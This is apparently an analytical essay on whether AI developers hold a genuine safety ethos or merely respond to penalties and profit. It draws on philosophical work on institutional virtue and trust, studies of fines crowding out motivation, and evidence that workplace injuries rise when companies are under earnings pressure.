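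Joint commitment gives Honest Tobacco some stability, because if one executive starts lying again on her own, the others can rebuke her. But if all of them decide that honesty is no longer profitable, they can cancel the commitment together, and then nobody has standing to complain. In the earlier example, a developer's *V* could likewise drop from $500 million to zero in a day.

Fricker means the stability condition to exclude companies like this one. De Rooij quotes a later paper in which she argues that values a group can drop when they no longer suit it are "mere lip service" and not an ethos. He replies that she explains an ethos as a joint commitment, which the members could also cancel together. He accepts that some commitments are hard to drop in practice, because most members care strongly about them or because a corporate charter binds the members. In those cases, he argues, the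 stability comes from the strong feelings or the charter rather than from the joint commitment.

We can draw a partial answer from *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* (Fricker, 2012), which describes how a shared commitment can become part of belonging to a group, so that giving it up feels like saying "I am not one of us". A commitment can also spread from a person's job to the rest of his life, as when a teacher first looks after his students' interests out of duty and gradually comes to care about them personally. If the directors of an AI developer had changed in these ways, they could still cancel their commitment to safety, but they would no longer want to, and each would be embarrassed to suggest it.

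This would take years, however, and it might not happen. Fricker's main example of a commitment taking hold this way is a racist police culture, so the process can entrench bad values as easily as good ones. De Rooij is right that agreement alone doesn't make a value resilient, so a developer's announcement that its board has adopted safety as a core value is weak evidence that the value would hold when safety costs a lot of money.

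Pettit asks for less than Fricker does. He allows that a disposition can protect people in every situation that might arise now without being very stable over the years. On his view, a board that would give up $500 million for safety today has the disposition, even if its successors won't. Fricker also wants the commitment to last, and a regulator should too, because it has to worry about next year's models. De Rooij mentions a related difference between virtues and skills. A person who gives up acting justly is no longer just, whereas a pianist who gives up playing is no less skilled. Similarly, a developer that abandons its safeguards no longer has a safety culture, though it may still know how to build them.

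### Can anyone know before the conflict comes?

Fricker's work on political freedom gives a reason to think there is a fact about what a developer would do if it faced a positive *g*, even if it never has, though a sceptic might deny this. She considers a woman whose country has no law against rape within marriage. The woman may be completely sure that her husband would never hurt her. On the republican view, which defines freedom as the absence of domination, she is still unfree, because if he did hurt her he would go unpunished. Whether she is free now depends on what would happen in that situation, even if it never arises.

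Pettit gives a similar example about character. A gold-digger who sponges on a rich friend is still disposed to sponge after the friend loses his money.

But a company's *V* is much harder to know than whether a law is missing, which anyone can check in the statute book. The best evidence about a developer comes from smaller conflicts. If it has accepted a *g* of $20 million, then $60 million, then $150 million for similar dangers, its *V* was at least $150 million at the time of the last decision. We can only guess whether it would hold out at $500 million, and the guess may be poor because that sum may be the first to threaten the directors' own jobs. Records of how the company made its decisions could help. Minutes in which the finance director compares the fine with the lost sales would suggest that incentives drive its compliance. Minutes in which nobody proposes an early release would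 suggest a genuine safety culture, unless everyone had already seen that the fine made early release pointless.

De Rooij argues that a company with no history can't have the virtue yet, even if it would pass every future test, because virtue takes time and practice to acquire and people praise a virtuous character partly for the effort that went into it. This would count against any recently founded AI developer, however sincere. The view is reasonable for praise but matters less for prediction, where a long record is useful mainly as evidence of what the company will do next.

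Even a well-established *V* would leave out the reasons behind a company's choices. In *On Love's Robustness*, Ferguson (2018) argues against Pettit that care that would persist across many situations is neither necessary nor sufficient for love, and that an act is loving because of the reasons behind it. A founder might turn down $500 million because he can't bear to be seen backing down after promising a delay. His company would then pass the stability condition, even though concern for the hospitals played no part in his decision.

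## Why must a shared ethos explain the conduct?

Concern for safety and a founder's pride aren't the only things that can keep a company's conduct steady when safety costs money. For example, three hypothetical developers each hold back a dangerous model for three months, although releasing it at once would bring in an extra $150 million. Alder's founders wrote the delay into the company's charter before they retired, and outside trustees will sue if the directors ignore it. Hazel's directors can't release a model without a digital key, which a government agency keeps for the first three months. At Rowan, the head of sales and the head of security must both approve a release, and they dislike each other so much that their quarrels delay every model by about three months.

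All three would also delay if the extra profit were $800 million, so they look even more reliable than a developer with a *V* of $500 million. But perhaps nobody at these companies cares what the model could do to a hospital. Suppose testers find a further danger that will take six months to fix. The charter, the agency's key and the quarrel all stop preventing release after three months, so nobody at the companies has a reason to wait longer, whereas a company that was waiting because of the danger would keep waiting.

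Somebody could make Rowan's arrangement last, even though it sounds fragile. In Cordell's variation on Fricker's debating society, which de Rooij discusses, the society's director picks members so that their prejudices balance. If the director also steps in whenever a new member would upset the balance, the society's neutrality is fairly stable. Cordell expects Fricker would still deny that the society has the virtue of neutrality, because its neutrality is a by-product of prejudice. De Rooij is more willing to say it has the virtue if the director has the society's authority and is carrying out the society's own aim of being neutral. Nobody at Rowan is carrying out a company aim of being safe.

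### What an ethos is

Fricker's 2021 chapter *Institutional Epistemic Vices*, about how institutions mishandle knowledge, develops an account of ethos as the institutional equivalent of a person's character. *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* (2021), which applies the account to governments, describes an ethos as "collective motivational dispositions and evaluative attitudes", meaning what people in the institution are inclined to pursue together and what they regard as good or bad. These inclinations must last and be robust enough that they would have survived different circumstances.

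A legal system with an ethos of justice, for example, values fair-mindedness and equality before the law. Its procedures, such as trial by jury, reflect those values and produce fair sentences. The ethos explains why the values, the procedures and the results fit together.

The same source compares two imaginary government departments that keep publishing inaccurate information about their work. One has outdated computer systems and no clear guidelines on accuracy. The other belongs to a new government that wants to hide embarrassing facts. On Fricker's account, both have a vice if the failure is their fault, but only the second has a bad motive. An AI developer that publishes misleading test results could similarly be disorganised or dishonest, and new software would fix only the disorganisation.

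An institution can also have good values that don't explain what it does. Fricker's main case is the BBC, which faced allegations of sexual misconduct. As de Rooij summarises it, the BBC had evidence of the misconduct and a motive to deal with it, but institutional pressures kept it from responding properly. So an assessor needs evidence that people at a developer sincerely care about safety and that their concern influences its decisions.

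### How rebuke is supposed to bind people

Fricker uses joint commitment to explain why people who share an ethos are bound by its values, since anyone who breaks the commitment is open to rebuke. In Gilbert's theory, the right to rebuke isn't a moral right. De Rooij compares it to a person's standing to reproach himself for skipping the exercise he had resolved to do. But when the commitment is to something good, a rebuke has what *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* calls a "double ethical aspect", because the person has both let down colleagues and turned away from a good end.

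Suppose a developer's staff have jointly committed to finishing every safety test, and a director proposes skipping the last few to meet a launch date. A tester can answer that this isn't what they agreed, and the director then owes her an explanation. She doesn't have to show that skipping the tests would lose the company money. At a company with no such commitment, that might be the only argument the director would listen to.

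This could make a real difference to how a company behaves, because most people dislike having to explain themselves to colleagues. But the tester could also rebuke the director for breaking an agreement that everyone had made for the money. *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* allows for this by interpreting Fricker's "commitment" broadly, so that people can commit by going along with an institution's expected behaviour because of social pressure, incentives or "calculated complicity". If an ethos requires nothing more, a company can have an ethos of safety even when every member is acting for a bonus. The ethos condition would then not distinguish safety culture from incentive-driven compliance.

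### Honest Tobacco

De Rooij invented the case of Honest Tobacco to expose this kind of weakness. The executives of the company, formerly called Healthy Tobacco, jointly commit to honesty for its own sake because honesty sells. The company will now be completely open about the health risks of smoking. De Rooij also stipulates that it is highly efficient, so it reliably does whatever it commits to, and that it puts the new policy into practice at once.

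As he reads Fricker's account, the company now has the virtue of honesty, because its executives have jointly committed to honest motives for honest reasons and reliably act on those motives as board members.

De Rooij's first objection is that this is too easy. He compares the executives to a thief who announces that he will be honest from now on. The thief may have a reason to behave better, but he doesn't yet have an honest character. De Rooij quotes the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who contrasts a change of character with a decision to stop having coffee at breakfast. A person can give up coffee overnight, but a change of character goes much deeper and normally takes years of practice.

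The philosopher Peter French thinks corporations could prove more dependable than human beings because of how they are built, and a company with strong procedures might behave honestly from the first day, without practice. De Rooij accepts that this is possible but denies that the company would deserve the same praise. He borrows Linda Zagzebski's argument about an imaginary machine that transforms people's characters. Someone who comes out of the machine honest has no history of good judgement behind her honesty, so we can't give her the credit we would give a person who had worked at it.

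This objection is stronger against Fricker than against a regulator. Fricker wants to praise and blame institutions in the ordinary way, so they must have earned the praise or blame. A regulator would be happy for every developer to walk through the machine.

De Rooij's second objection is that the executives can cancel their commitment together whenever honesty stops paying, which the threat of rebuke can't prevent.

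### How could Fricker reply?

She could say that the executives never made the commitment that the story attributes to them. *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* requires commitment to a good end because the end is good, and people can't adopt that reason simply because it would be useful. Suppose a man learns that his employer will promote him if he comes to love jazz for its own sake. He can buy records and go to concerts, and after a few years he may really love it, but he can't love it just by deciding to. Honest Tobacco's executives can likewise adopt a policy of honesty in one meeting, but they can't start valuing honesty for its own sake by the same kind of decision.

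The reply works only if Fricker gives up another claim in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, that people who jointly commit to a motive thereby come to possess it as members of the group. If sincere valuing takes longer than a meeting, the commitment can't create the motive by itself and can only start a process that might eventually produce it.

Fricker could also insist on the stricter standard for passengers, who must go along with a good motive "for broadly the right reasons". Honest Tobacco's executives go along for the money, so they aren't proper passengers, and the company has no virtue. This seems to be her best reply, but it requires her to reject the broader reading, on which calculated complicity is enough. It also makes a company's virtue depend mostly on the members' reasons in the boardroom, where she had made it depend on joint commitment.

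The executives' private feelings would still be irrelevant. Honest Tobacco doesn't qualify because profit is still their reason when they act as board members.

### De Rooij's alternative

De Rooij proposes replacing joint commitment with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. He takes the theory from List and Pettit's work on group agents. In a company, emails and memos carry information, as nerve cells do in a brain.

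He sets three requirements for a company to have a virtue of the kind that involves good motives:

- Stability: the trait has to withstand sudden changes and opposing motives.
- Responsiveness to good motives, which he calls the normativity requirement: the company has to act on good reasons, and pursue good ends for their own sake.
- Responsibility: the company has to have built up the trait over time, so that it deserves the credit.

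A company becomes responsive to good motives when it starts using its stated values to accept or reject proposals. De Rooij imagines IKEA adopting environmental values and starting a recycling programme because of them. The warehouse workers who flatten the cardboard may not care about the environment, but the company authorised the work for an environmental reason.

De Rooij suggests securing stability through legal charters, independent oversight boards, trustees, promotions for people who uphold the values and penalties for people who don't. Fricker accepts that bonuses work well for some tasks but thinks they fall short where people need to act "in the right spirit". De Rooij replies that only the company as a whole needs a good motive, and that it can have one even if all its members are vicious, as long as it reliably gets them to carry out its decisions.

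That is hard to accept at the top of a company. If the warehouse workers recycle for a bonus, whoever set the bonus still has the environmental aim. But if every director also supports the aim for a bonus, and shareholders pay the bonus because green products sell, it is unclear where in the company the environment is valued for its own sake. A functionalist can answer only by asking what the company would do if green products stopped selling. If it would drop the programme, its goal was sales. So de Rooij's second requirement depends heavily on the same hypothetical conflicts as the stability condition, although it adds that the conduct must follow the good end. It would still exclude Alder, Hazel and Rowan, because nothing in those companies adjusts the length of the delay to the danger.

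De Rooij uses organisational routines to meet the requirement of responsibility. These are the recurring ways in which an organisation hires, sells or manufactures. He draws on a review by the researcher Marcus Becker, who treats routines as the organisational equivalent of a person's habits. Each time people carry out a routine, they can repeat it or change it based on what happened last time. A company with a history of sexist hiring may gradually settle on fair procedures, while one that keeps getting away with fraud may make it routine. Such routines result from many judgements that could have gone differently, so de Rooij thinks they can justify praise or blame.

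De Rooij's example of the bad direction is the American energy company Enron, as Ronald Sims and Johannes Brinkmann described it in 2003. Enron began with thorough ethics codes and a large corporate citizenship programme. Its employees then broke one norm after another in pursuit of profit, and each breach became easier, until fraud was routine. The case supports de Rooij's claim that character builds up through repetition, and suggests that an assessor should pay more attention to a developer's last twenty release decisions than to its code of conduct.

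### What if the motives are mixed?

Companies usually have several reasons for delaying a dangerous model, so "explain" needs a more exact meaning. The ethos might have to be enough to produce the delay without penalties. It might have to be necessary, so that the company would have released the model without it. Or it might only have to contribute to the decision.

Suppose four developers would each gain $200 million in sales by releasing a model immediately, but all four delay. They face different expected penalties, and their shared concern for safety, the only source of *V* here, is stronger in some than in others.

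| Developer | Expected penalty | *V* | Without the penalty | Without the ethos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | $300 million | $500 million | Delays | Delays |
| Cedar | $50 million | $500 million | Delays | Releases |
| Aspen | $120 million | $100 million | Releases | Releases |
| Willow | $300 million | $50 million | Releases | Delays |

If the ethos had to be necessary for the conduct, a company could gain a virtue just because the law got weaker, which shouldn't be possible. Maple would fail the test because the penalty alone would have made it wait. But if a court cut the expected penalty to $50 million, Maple would be in exactly Cedar's position and would pass.

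Requiring a shared ethos only to contribute to the conduct is too lenient. Willow's directors may sincerely mention the hospitals in their meeting, and their concern may make them a little more comfortable with the decision, but they would still release the model as soon as the penalty disappeared.

Maple and Cedar meet the remaining condition, sufficiency. Aspen is a harder case. Without its concern for safety, the model would be on the market, but that concern is not enough without the law. If virtue comes in degrees, as Byerly and Byerly hold, Aspen has some of it. Whether Aspen has enough depends on how much harm the model could be expected to do.

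The ethos must explain the conduct as well as be sufficient for it, because a motive can be strong enough to produce an action without having produced it. A strong swimmer may be ready to rescue a drowning child when the lifeguard gets there first. The swimmer's courage is real, but it doesn't explain the rescue. Similarly, Maple's finance director might cancel a release because of the fine before anyone else has considered the danger. One such decision isn't evidence against Maple's ethos. But if every decision happened this way, the ethos would explain none of Maple's conduct, however strong it might be.

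The ethos condition is best understood as requiring that concern for safety regularly play a part in the company's decisions and that, when the danger is serious, it be strong enough for the company to make the same decisions without the penalties. It doesn't have to be the only motive or the one the company started with. Honest Tobacco's executives could begin by telling the truth for money and, after ten years of answering customers' questions honestly, come to feel ashamed to lie.

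### Does a charter show an ethos or replace one?

A company that doubts its future resolve can bind itself in advance. De Rooij notes that in some countries, including the Netherlands, a corporation's founding articles must state legally binding objectives, and executives who act against them risk being sued. Changing the articles usually takes time and money and requires the consent of people other than the executives.

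De Rooij argues against Fricker that a charter is external to the joint commitment, so it can't show that the commitment itself is stable. Yet in his own account, he counts a charter among the things that make a company's virtue stable. The two claims are consistent, because a functionalist regards the charter as part of how the company works. But they leave open whether a company bound by its charter cares about safety or merely can't act otherwise.

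Kaeslin (2024), in *Virtuous Collective Attention*, gives a reason to see such rules as part of the virtue. She objects that Fricker requires a group to be reliable without explaining how it becomes so. Her explanation starts from Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a self-controlled one. Both are committed to eating healthy food and do so, but the self-controlled person has to fight an inclination to eat sweets, while the virtuous person's inclinations already agree with the commitment. A group has no body or feelings to train, so Kaeslin argues that it acquires the right inclinations by writing its commitment into policies, procedures and rules that work whatever its members want.

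Her distinction applies well to release decisions. One developer releases every model on its scheduled date unless the board intervenes, so directors who care about safety have to oppose their own company's schedule each time. That company is self-controlled at best. Another releases no model until the safety team has signed off, which makes caution its normal way of working.

Besides rules, Kaeslin requires a commitment to the good end that belongs to the roles that make up the group. A university department can stay committed to thorough research while its professors come and go, because each new professor takes on the commitment with the job. Alder doesn't meet this requirement, because although its directors inherited the founders' rule, their role involves no commitment to safety beyond avoiding the trustees' lawsuit.

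Signing a charter can still be good evidence of what the signers care about. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party shows that he cares about not driving drunk, but we learn little about what he would do if he got the keys back at midnight. We learn even less if his insurer gives him a discount for handing them over. Similarly, a developer that signs away its power to release dangerous models shows concern for safety if it gives up something valuable and gets little in return. If investors had demanded the charter, or a publicity firm had recommended it, a company with little concern for safety might also have signed.

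After the signing, the charter protects the existing ethos as long as the directors would have made the same decisions anyway. If they come to obey it solely because they have to, it has replaced the ethos. The public may be just as safe in the cases the charter covers, but no charter covers everything. It can require "adequate safeguards" for a model, but somebody still has to decide whether a new safeguard is adequate for a danger that its drafters never imagined. Directors who cared only about staying within the wording would choose the cheapest interpretation that their lawyers could defend.

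## Does the motive matter if the conduct is reliable?

Most people board a plane without wondering whether the airline cares about them or only fears the cost of a crash. Similarly, if law, customers and investors make an AI developer hold back every dangerous model, asking why it does so may seem pedantic.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley defended a view close to this one in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017). Philosophers usually distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on something. A camper relies on her tent to keep her dry, but if it leaks, she has no reason to resent it, though she might resent a friend who had promised to mend it. Hawley accepts that this distinction matters between people, but she tentatively concludes that for groups and organisations, reliability is "all that we need".

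One might object that we could then never feel betrayed by a company that misled us. Hawley replies that we can blame individuals instead. She compares an organisation's public statement to a reading from a complex machine. If the reading is wrong, we can blame the people who designed, operated or maintained the machine. We can blame them without knowing who they are, just as a homeowner can resent whoever wrote graffiti on her door.

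Hawley also explains why we need the idea of trustworthiness for people in particular. We can't demand that other people be reliable in every way that would suit us, so we need a word for the cases where they owe us that reliability. But we can demand that institutions, or "at least" public ones, be reliable in the ways that matter to us. AI developers are mostly private companies, but a legislature can impose the same demand on them. On this view, a regulator should insist on safe releases and punish the executives responsible for unsafe ones, without trying to judge the company's character.

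Hawley notes that judgements of reliability can depend heavily on the range of cases one considers. An alarm clock that rings on time today may still be useless over a week. A developer that has held back twenty dangerous models under heavy penalties has shown that it is reliable under such penalties. If a regulator also wants it to be reliable when penalties are light, the regulator is already asking it to meet the stability condition, and the developer's motives are part of the evidence for whether it does. So even if Hawley is right that reliability is all we need from a company, we would still have to investigate its motives to find out whether it is reliable.

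### Can we assume that profit decides?

Some writers on AI think this investigation is a waste of time because the answer is obvious. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and investors can pay for, and they expect a return. A developer that gives up $500 million for safety this year has $500 million less to spend on chips, and its backers may move their money to a less scrupulous rival. Even founders who care about safety must therefore act like profit-maximisers or fall behind. These writers conclude that the public should treat developers as ordinary companies, expect them to drop safety frameworks that become inconvenient, and concentrate on legislation.

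This argument relies on a claim about motive, that competition reduces every surviving developer's *V* to almost nothing. Competition surely limits *V*, but how much depends on the developer's lead over its rivals and its investors' patience. A company with a year's lead can survive a three-month delay that would ruin a company with no lead. If developers differ like this, an outsider who assumes they are all the same will make worse predictions than one who checks for these differences.

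Others think profit will do more for safety than altruism could. Lawsuits, fines and nervous investors get a company's attention, while charities that work on AI safety depend on a few donors and can lose their funding suddenly. Computer security is an encouraging precedent, because companies began to pay for protection as break-ins became more expensive, and a large industry grew up to sell it.

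But a bank buys security software because the bank itself loses money in a break-in. If a model helps an amateur attack a hospital, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer. Their losses affect the developer's profits only if a court, a regulator or public anger makes it pay. So the profit motive can protect bystanders only as well as the rules and pressures that direct it, and a developer driven by profit has a reason to weaken them.

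### What "unreliable" leaves out

Replying to Hawley in *Diagnosing Institutionalized 'Distrustworthiness'* (2023), Fricker argues that if we judge institutions only by their reliability, we miss part of why they go wrong. Her example is the Reid technique, a method of interrogating suspects. According to the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, American police use it in the vast majority of their interrogations.

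Fricker describes the method in a companion paper, *Institutionalized Testimonial Injustices* (2023). An officer first holds a friendly interview and decides whether the suspect is lying. If the officer thinks so, interrogators begin a nine-step process that presumes guilt. They isolate the suspect, present evidence that may be invented, reject denials even if they are true, and suggest face-saving excuses for the crime. Police in all fifty states may legally lie to adult suspects, and most states also let them lie to minors. In 1988, police told seventeen-year-old Marty Tankleff that his father had woken from a coma and named him as the attacker. Tankleff confessed to murdering his parents and spent more than seventeen years in prison before a court overturned his conviction.

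An audience member once asked the president of a company that teaches an interrogation technique whether it might make innocent people confess. He answered, "No, because we don't interrogate innocent people."

Researchers have linked the Reid technique to a higher risk of false confessions, so it is fair to call it unreliable. A police force with poor interpreters and broken recorders might produce just as many, but it could fix the problem by replacing them. That would do little about the Reid technique, because its chief aim is to get a confession rather than the truth. Once a suspect confesses, police often close the investigation and overlook evidence of innocence, and the suspect can rarely take the confession back. Britain changed the aim in 1993, after several notorious miscarriages of justice, when it introduced its PEACE model, which trains officers to look for facts and avoid leading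 questions and heavy pressure.

The aim can also affect conduct outside the interrogation room. The Cato Institute argues that officers who learn to justify and practise deception there carry the habit into other police work, where lying is illegal. This is an argument, not measured evidence, but a count of false confessions could miss such an effect.

Hawley could reply that we should blame the people who wrote the manual and demand that police be reliable at finding the truth. That seems right about blame, but Fricker points out that the suspect will still count as guilty even if the interrogator privately doubts the confession. Replacing the interrogators would change little if their successors followed the same method. So predicting the results requires knowing what the procedures are designed to achieve.

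An AI developer could have the same problem. Suppose its managers fix a launch date and then ask the testers for a report that supports it. The testers may be honest and deliver a thorough report every time, but still look for flaws in the test when a result is surprising and report it without further checks when it is reassuring. An outsider who checked only whether the reports arrived on time would find the company very reliable.

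However, the case concerns a bad aim that leads to bad conduct, so it doesn't show that a good motive adds anything when conduct is already good. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) summarises Fricker's other reasons for caring about institutional trustworthiness. One is that people get help from a trustworthy institution just by showing that they need it. A patient who arrives at a hospital with a broken leg gets treatment because the hospital is committed to caring for people who depend on it.

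This fits AI developers less well, since people whom a model puts at risk may never deal with its developer. De Proost and Pozzi add that people sometimes have to depend on an institution they distrust, as patients do when they fear biased treatment but have nowhere else to go. Hospital staff can't opt out of the risk from a developer's model either, so advising them not to rely on companies they distrust is useless.

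A developer may also owe more to the people who act on its promises. Clark (2024), in a thesis on trust in business, argues that someone who offers her reliability as a reason for another person to act takes on an obligation to that person. If a developer publishes a safety framework and lawmakers delay a bill because of it, the developer has arguably taken on such an obligation to them. If so, a developer that treats its framework as publicity has wronged the lawmakers, even if it hasn't yet broken a promise.

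### When motive changes the forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust is important especially when no outside force compels the other person to do what we need. This suggests that a regulator should care most about a developer's motives where it can't compel the conduct it needs. If the law requires incident reports within three days, inspectors check every report, and the fine for lateness is large, a careful company and a cynical one will both file on time, so Hawley's view is good enough in that case.

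Incentive-driven compliance is less adequate for a hazard that no rule covers. Suppose testers notice by chance that a model sometimes talks anxious users out of taking their medication. The developer's framework covers only cyberattacks and weapons, and no law mentions the problem. A developer with a safety culture would investigate because people could get hurt, while an incentive-driven one would investigate if it expected lawsuits or bad press. Liability law can fill some of the gap because it can cover harms that no legislator foresaw. But a victim usually has to show that the model caused the harm, which is difficult if the victim was already anxious about the medication.

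Motive also matters when a violation is unlikely to be detected. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and the penalty for skipping it is $100 million. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing, the expected penalty is $10 million, so an incentive-driven developer runs the test. For a model used only inside the company, the chance may be 1%. The expected penalty is then $1 million, which is less than the cost of the test, so the same developer skips it. An outsider who studied only the models on sale would not discover this, because the developer tests all of those.

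Incentives can also change faster than regulators can respond. If a court strikes down a fine in March and the legislature doesn't replace it until November, an incentive-driven developer could publish a model's weights in the meantime. A regulator who misjudges a company can order a recall of most products, but no later law could get back every copy of the weights.

### Can penalties weaken the motive?

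Economists and psychologists have found that a penalty can weaken the motive people already had, an effect they call crowding out. A fine could therefore reduce the company's concern for safety and change *V*, which the analysis so far has assumed fines don't affect.

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted the late parents for four weeks and then introduced a fine for twelve. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study, also titled *A Fine Is A Price*, lists ten centres, six with a fine and four without as a control group. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time.

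According to the consultancy Zviran, there were about eight cases of lateness a week per centre before the fine. After the fine began, lateness rose steadily to about twice that level. It did not change significantly at the centres without a fine. The researchers removed the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high for the rest of the study.

*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, summarises the usual explanation, which is that the fine worked like a price and turned the extra care into something parents could buy. A late parent who had been imposing on a teacher was now using a cheap service. Gneezy and Rustichini also point out that a penalty can change what people know. Parents may have worried about what the centre would do if they kept coming late, and they learned from the fine that the penalty was 10 shekels.

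The same could happen at an AI developer. Suppose its engineers have always refused to skip a safety test because skipping it would be wrong. A new law then sets a fine for skipping the test, and the finance department adds the fine to the budget. The next time a launch runs late, a manager can suggest skipping the test and paying the fine, which nobody would have thought of suggesting before.

The size of the fine then determines whether the law makes the public less safe. A developer delays a dangerous model if the sales it would gain by releasing immediately don't exceed its *V* plus the expected penalty. Suppose its *V* starts at $100 million, and any fine permanently lowers it to $40 million.

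| | *V* | Expected penalty | Most it would give up in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Small fine | $40 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| Large fine | $40 million | $300 million | $340 million |
| Large fine, later repealed | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |

The small fine makes the developer less safe because it reduces concern for safety by more than it increases deterrence. The large fine makes the developer much safer while it lasts. But if the legislature repeals it, the developer is more dangerous than if the fine had never existed, and nobody could have learned this from the developer's conduct under the fine.

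A study of ten day-care centres is weak evidence. It followed parents, who had a personal relationship with the teacher, not companies, which routinely treat fines as costs. The fine was tiny. The researchers watched for only a few weeks after removing it, so they couldn't tell whether parents would eventually have become as punctual as before.

Later evidence is mixed. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson reported in 2008 that when they offered a small payment to Swedish women who might become blood donors, the share who came forward fell from 52% to 30%. The share recovered when the women could give the money to charity. Men's behaviour didn't change significantly. But when Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of blood donation in 2013, they found that rewards usually increased donations.

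A French city also tried fining parents who came late to its day-care centres, but lateness did not increase as it had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and explained the fine by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude the child as a last resort. These features make the fine look much less like the price of a service.

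Crowding out happens in some settings but is far from inevitable. It seems most likely when a penalty is small, comes without a reason and applies to people who were already behaving well out of consideration for others. The French result suggests that a regulator can reduce the risk by explaining what the rule is for and adding non-financial penalties for repeated breaches. This is not a case for having no penalties, because they can't crowd out concern for safety in a developer that has none.

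### Compliance programmes and integrity programmes

In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), the Harvard business ethicist Lynn Sharp Paine drew a related contrast between two ways of managing a company's conduct. A compliance programme is meant to prevent lawbreaking. Lawyers usually run it, and they rely on rules, audits and punishment, assuming that employees follow their own material interests. In an integrity programme, managers try to get employees to govern themselves by standards the company has chosen. They still use audits and punishment, but they also build the standards into planning, promotions and targets.

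One of Paine's examples is the retailer Sears, whose car repair shops were accused in 1992 of selling customers unnecessary parts and services. Sears had set work quotas for its mechanics and sales quotas for the staff who advised customers. Employees who couldn't meet their quotas honestly could meet them by selling work that customers didn't need. A rule against overcharging would have left the pressure from the quotas in place. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it trained its staff in the safety framework but paid them bonuses for launching on time.

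Paine's contrast helps with hazards that no rule covers, because people who have learned only the rules have nothing to apply to them. But her evidence consists of cases, which can show how a programme might work but not how often it does. A company can also start an integrity programme for the same reason Honest Tobacco adopted honesty. Lawyers and publicity firms can recommend one, especially where courts are more lenient towards companies that have it. An assessor would learn more from what happens to an employee who misses a target because she followed the company's standards than from the programme itself.

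### Trusting a developer too much

If motives matter, people may be tempted to relax the rules for developers with good ones. The best practical argument for Hawley's position is that a regulator who ignores character avoids this temptation.

Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $50 million in delays. Without the rule, an incentive-driven developer would release a model expected to do $600 million of harm to outsiders, while a developer with a genuine safety culture would still hold it back. If a regulator is 80% sure that the developer is genuine, waiving the rule saves $50 million but adds a 20% chance of the release, for an expected harm of $120 million. The regulator would have to be about 92% sure to break even, and the developer would get the savings while the public bore the risk.

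Few outsiders could be that sure. If the rule also weakened the developer's concern for safety, waiving it would look somewhat better, but the regulator could deal with that by designing the rule more carefully, as the French city did.

Trusting developers for their good character also makes the evidence of that character less reliable. Once a reputation for it earns a developer lighter rules, looking responsible becomes profitable, so an incentive-driven developer will fund ethics boards and safety research and give sombre speeches. The critics who treat developers as ordinary companies similarly fear that legislators will see safety frameworks and either conclude that the companies have the problem under control and lose interest in binding law, or copy the companies' wording into it.

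Ignoring motives would also cause problems. A regulator that assumed every developer was equally cynical would spread its inspectors evenly, when it could send more of them to the company whose testers work to a fixed launch date. It might also dismiss a sincere warning about a new hazard as lobbying. Doubts about a developer's motives are a good reason to inspect it more often. If the regulator trusts a developer's motives, that is a poor reason to drop a rule, but it could ask the developer to help identify hazards that the rules don't yet cover, which would do little harm if the trust proved misplaced.

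## What happens in other industries when safety costs more or checks lapse?

Many American companies must record worker injuries, and publicly traded ones publish their earnings every quarter. Economists have combined these records to test whether more workers get hurt when money is tight. Other researchers have compared what organisations do when an inspector or monitor is present with what they do otherwise.

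### Injuries when earnings are tight

Stock analysts forecast each company's quarterly earnings, and investors can react badly to even a tiny shortfall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel give the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent. A company about to fall slightly short can close the gap by cutting training or making people work faster.

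Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for injuries that such savings might cause. They took the injury records that workplaces had sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, between 2002 and 2011, and linked them to the parent companies' earnings. The data included more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They singled out companies that had met the forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents, because those were the most likely to have strained to meet it.

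The median workplace in that group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 elsewhere. Caskey and Ozel estimate the difference at roughly 12%, and UCLA Anderson Review gives a range of 5% to 15% after controlling for other factors.

Overwork and cost-cutting both seem to have contributed to the injuries. In the companies that had narrowly met their forecast, 10% more output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries. Injuries also rose as these companies cut discretionary spending, a broad category that stands in for safety spending, which companies don't report.

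The main weakness is that companies weren't randomly assigned to the pressured group, so they may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. The comparison group also includes companies that missed their forecast by a cent or two, presumably under much the same pressure. Some of them may have missed because they refused to cut corners, while others cut corners and missed anyway. An assessor would very much like to find the companies that refused, but can't identify them from the averages.

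Caskey and Ozel think managers overlook safety when a target is close because an injury seems remote and its costs come later. In a news article about the study, Magelssen (2017) makes the choice sound more deliberate, writing that managers "may risk damaging the health and safety of workers to please investors". A reminder may be enough for a manager who has overlooked a danger, but one who has accepted it needs a stronger reason to act. We can't tell from the injury records which is more common. Either way, the company would fall short of INSAG's definition of safety culture, because safety didn't get the attention it deserved.

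Other economists have used the same method to study harm to people outside the company, which is more like the danger from an AI model. Unlike workers, people who live near a factory can't ask for higher pay in return for the danger. A 2022 study found that American companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecast than when they missed or beat it by a wide margin. This makes it less likely that the injury result was a fluke, although both results share the weaknesses of the method.

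### When a company runs short of cash

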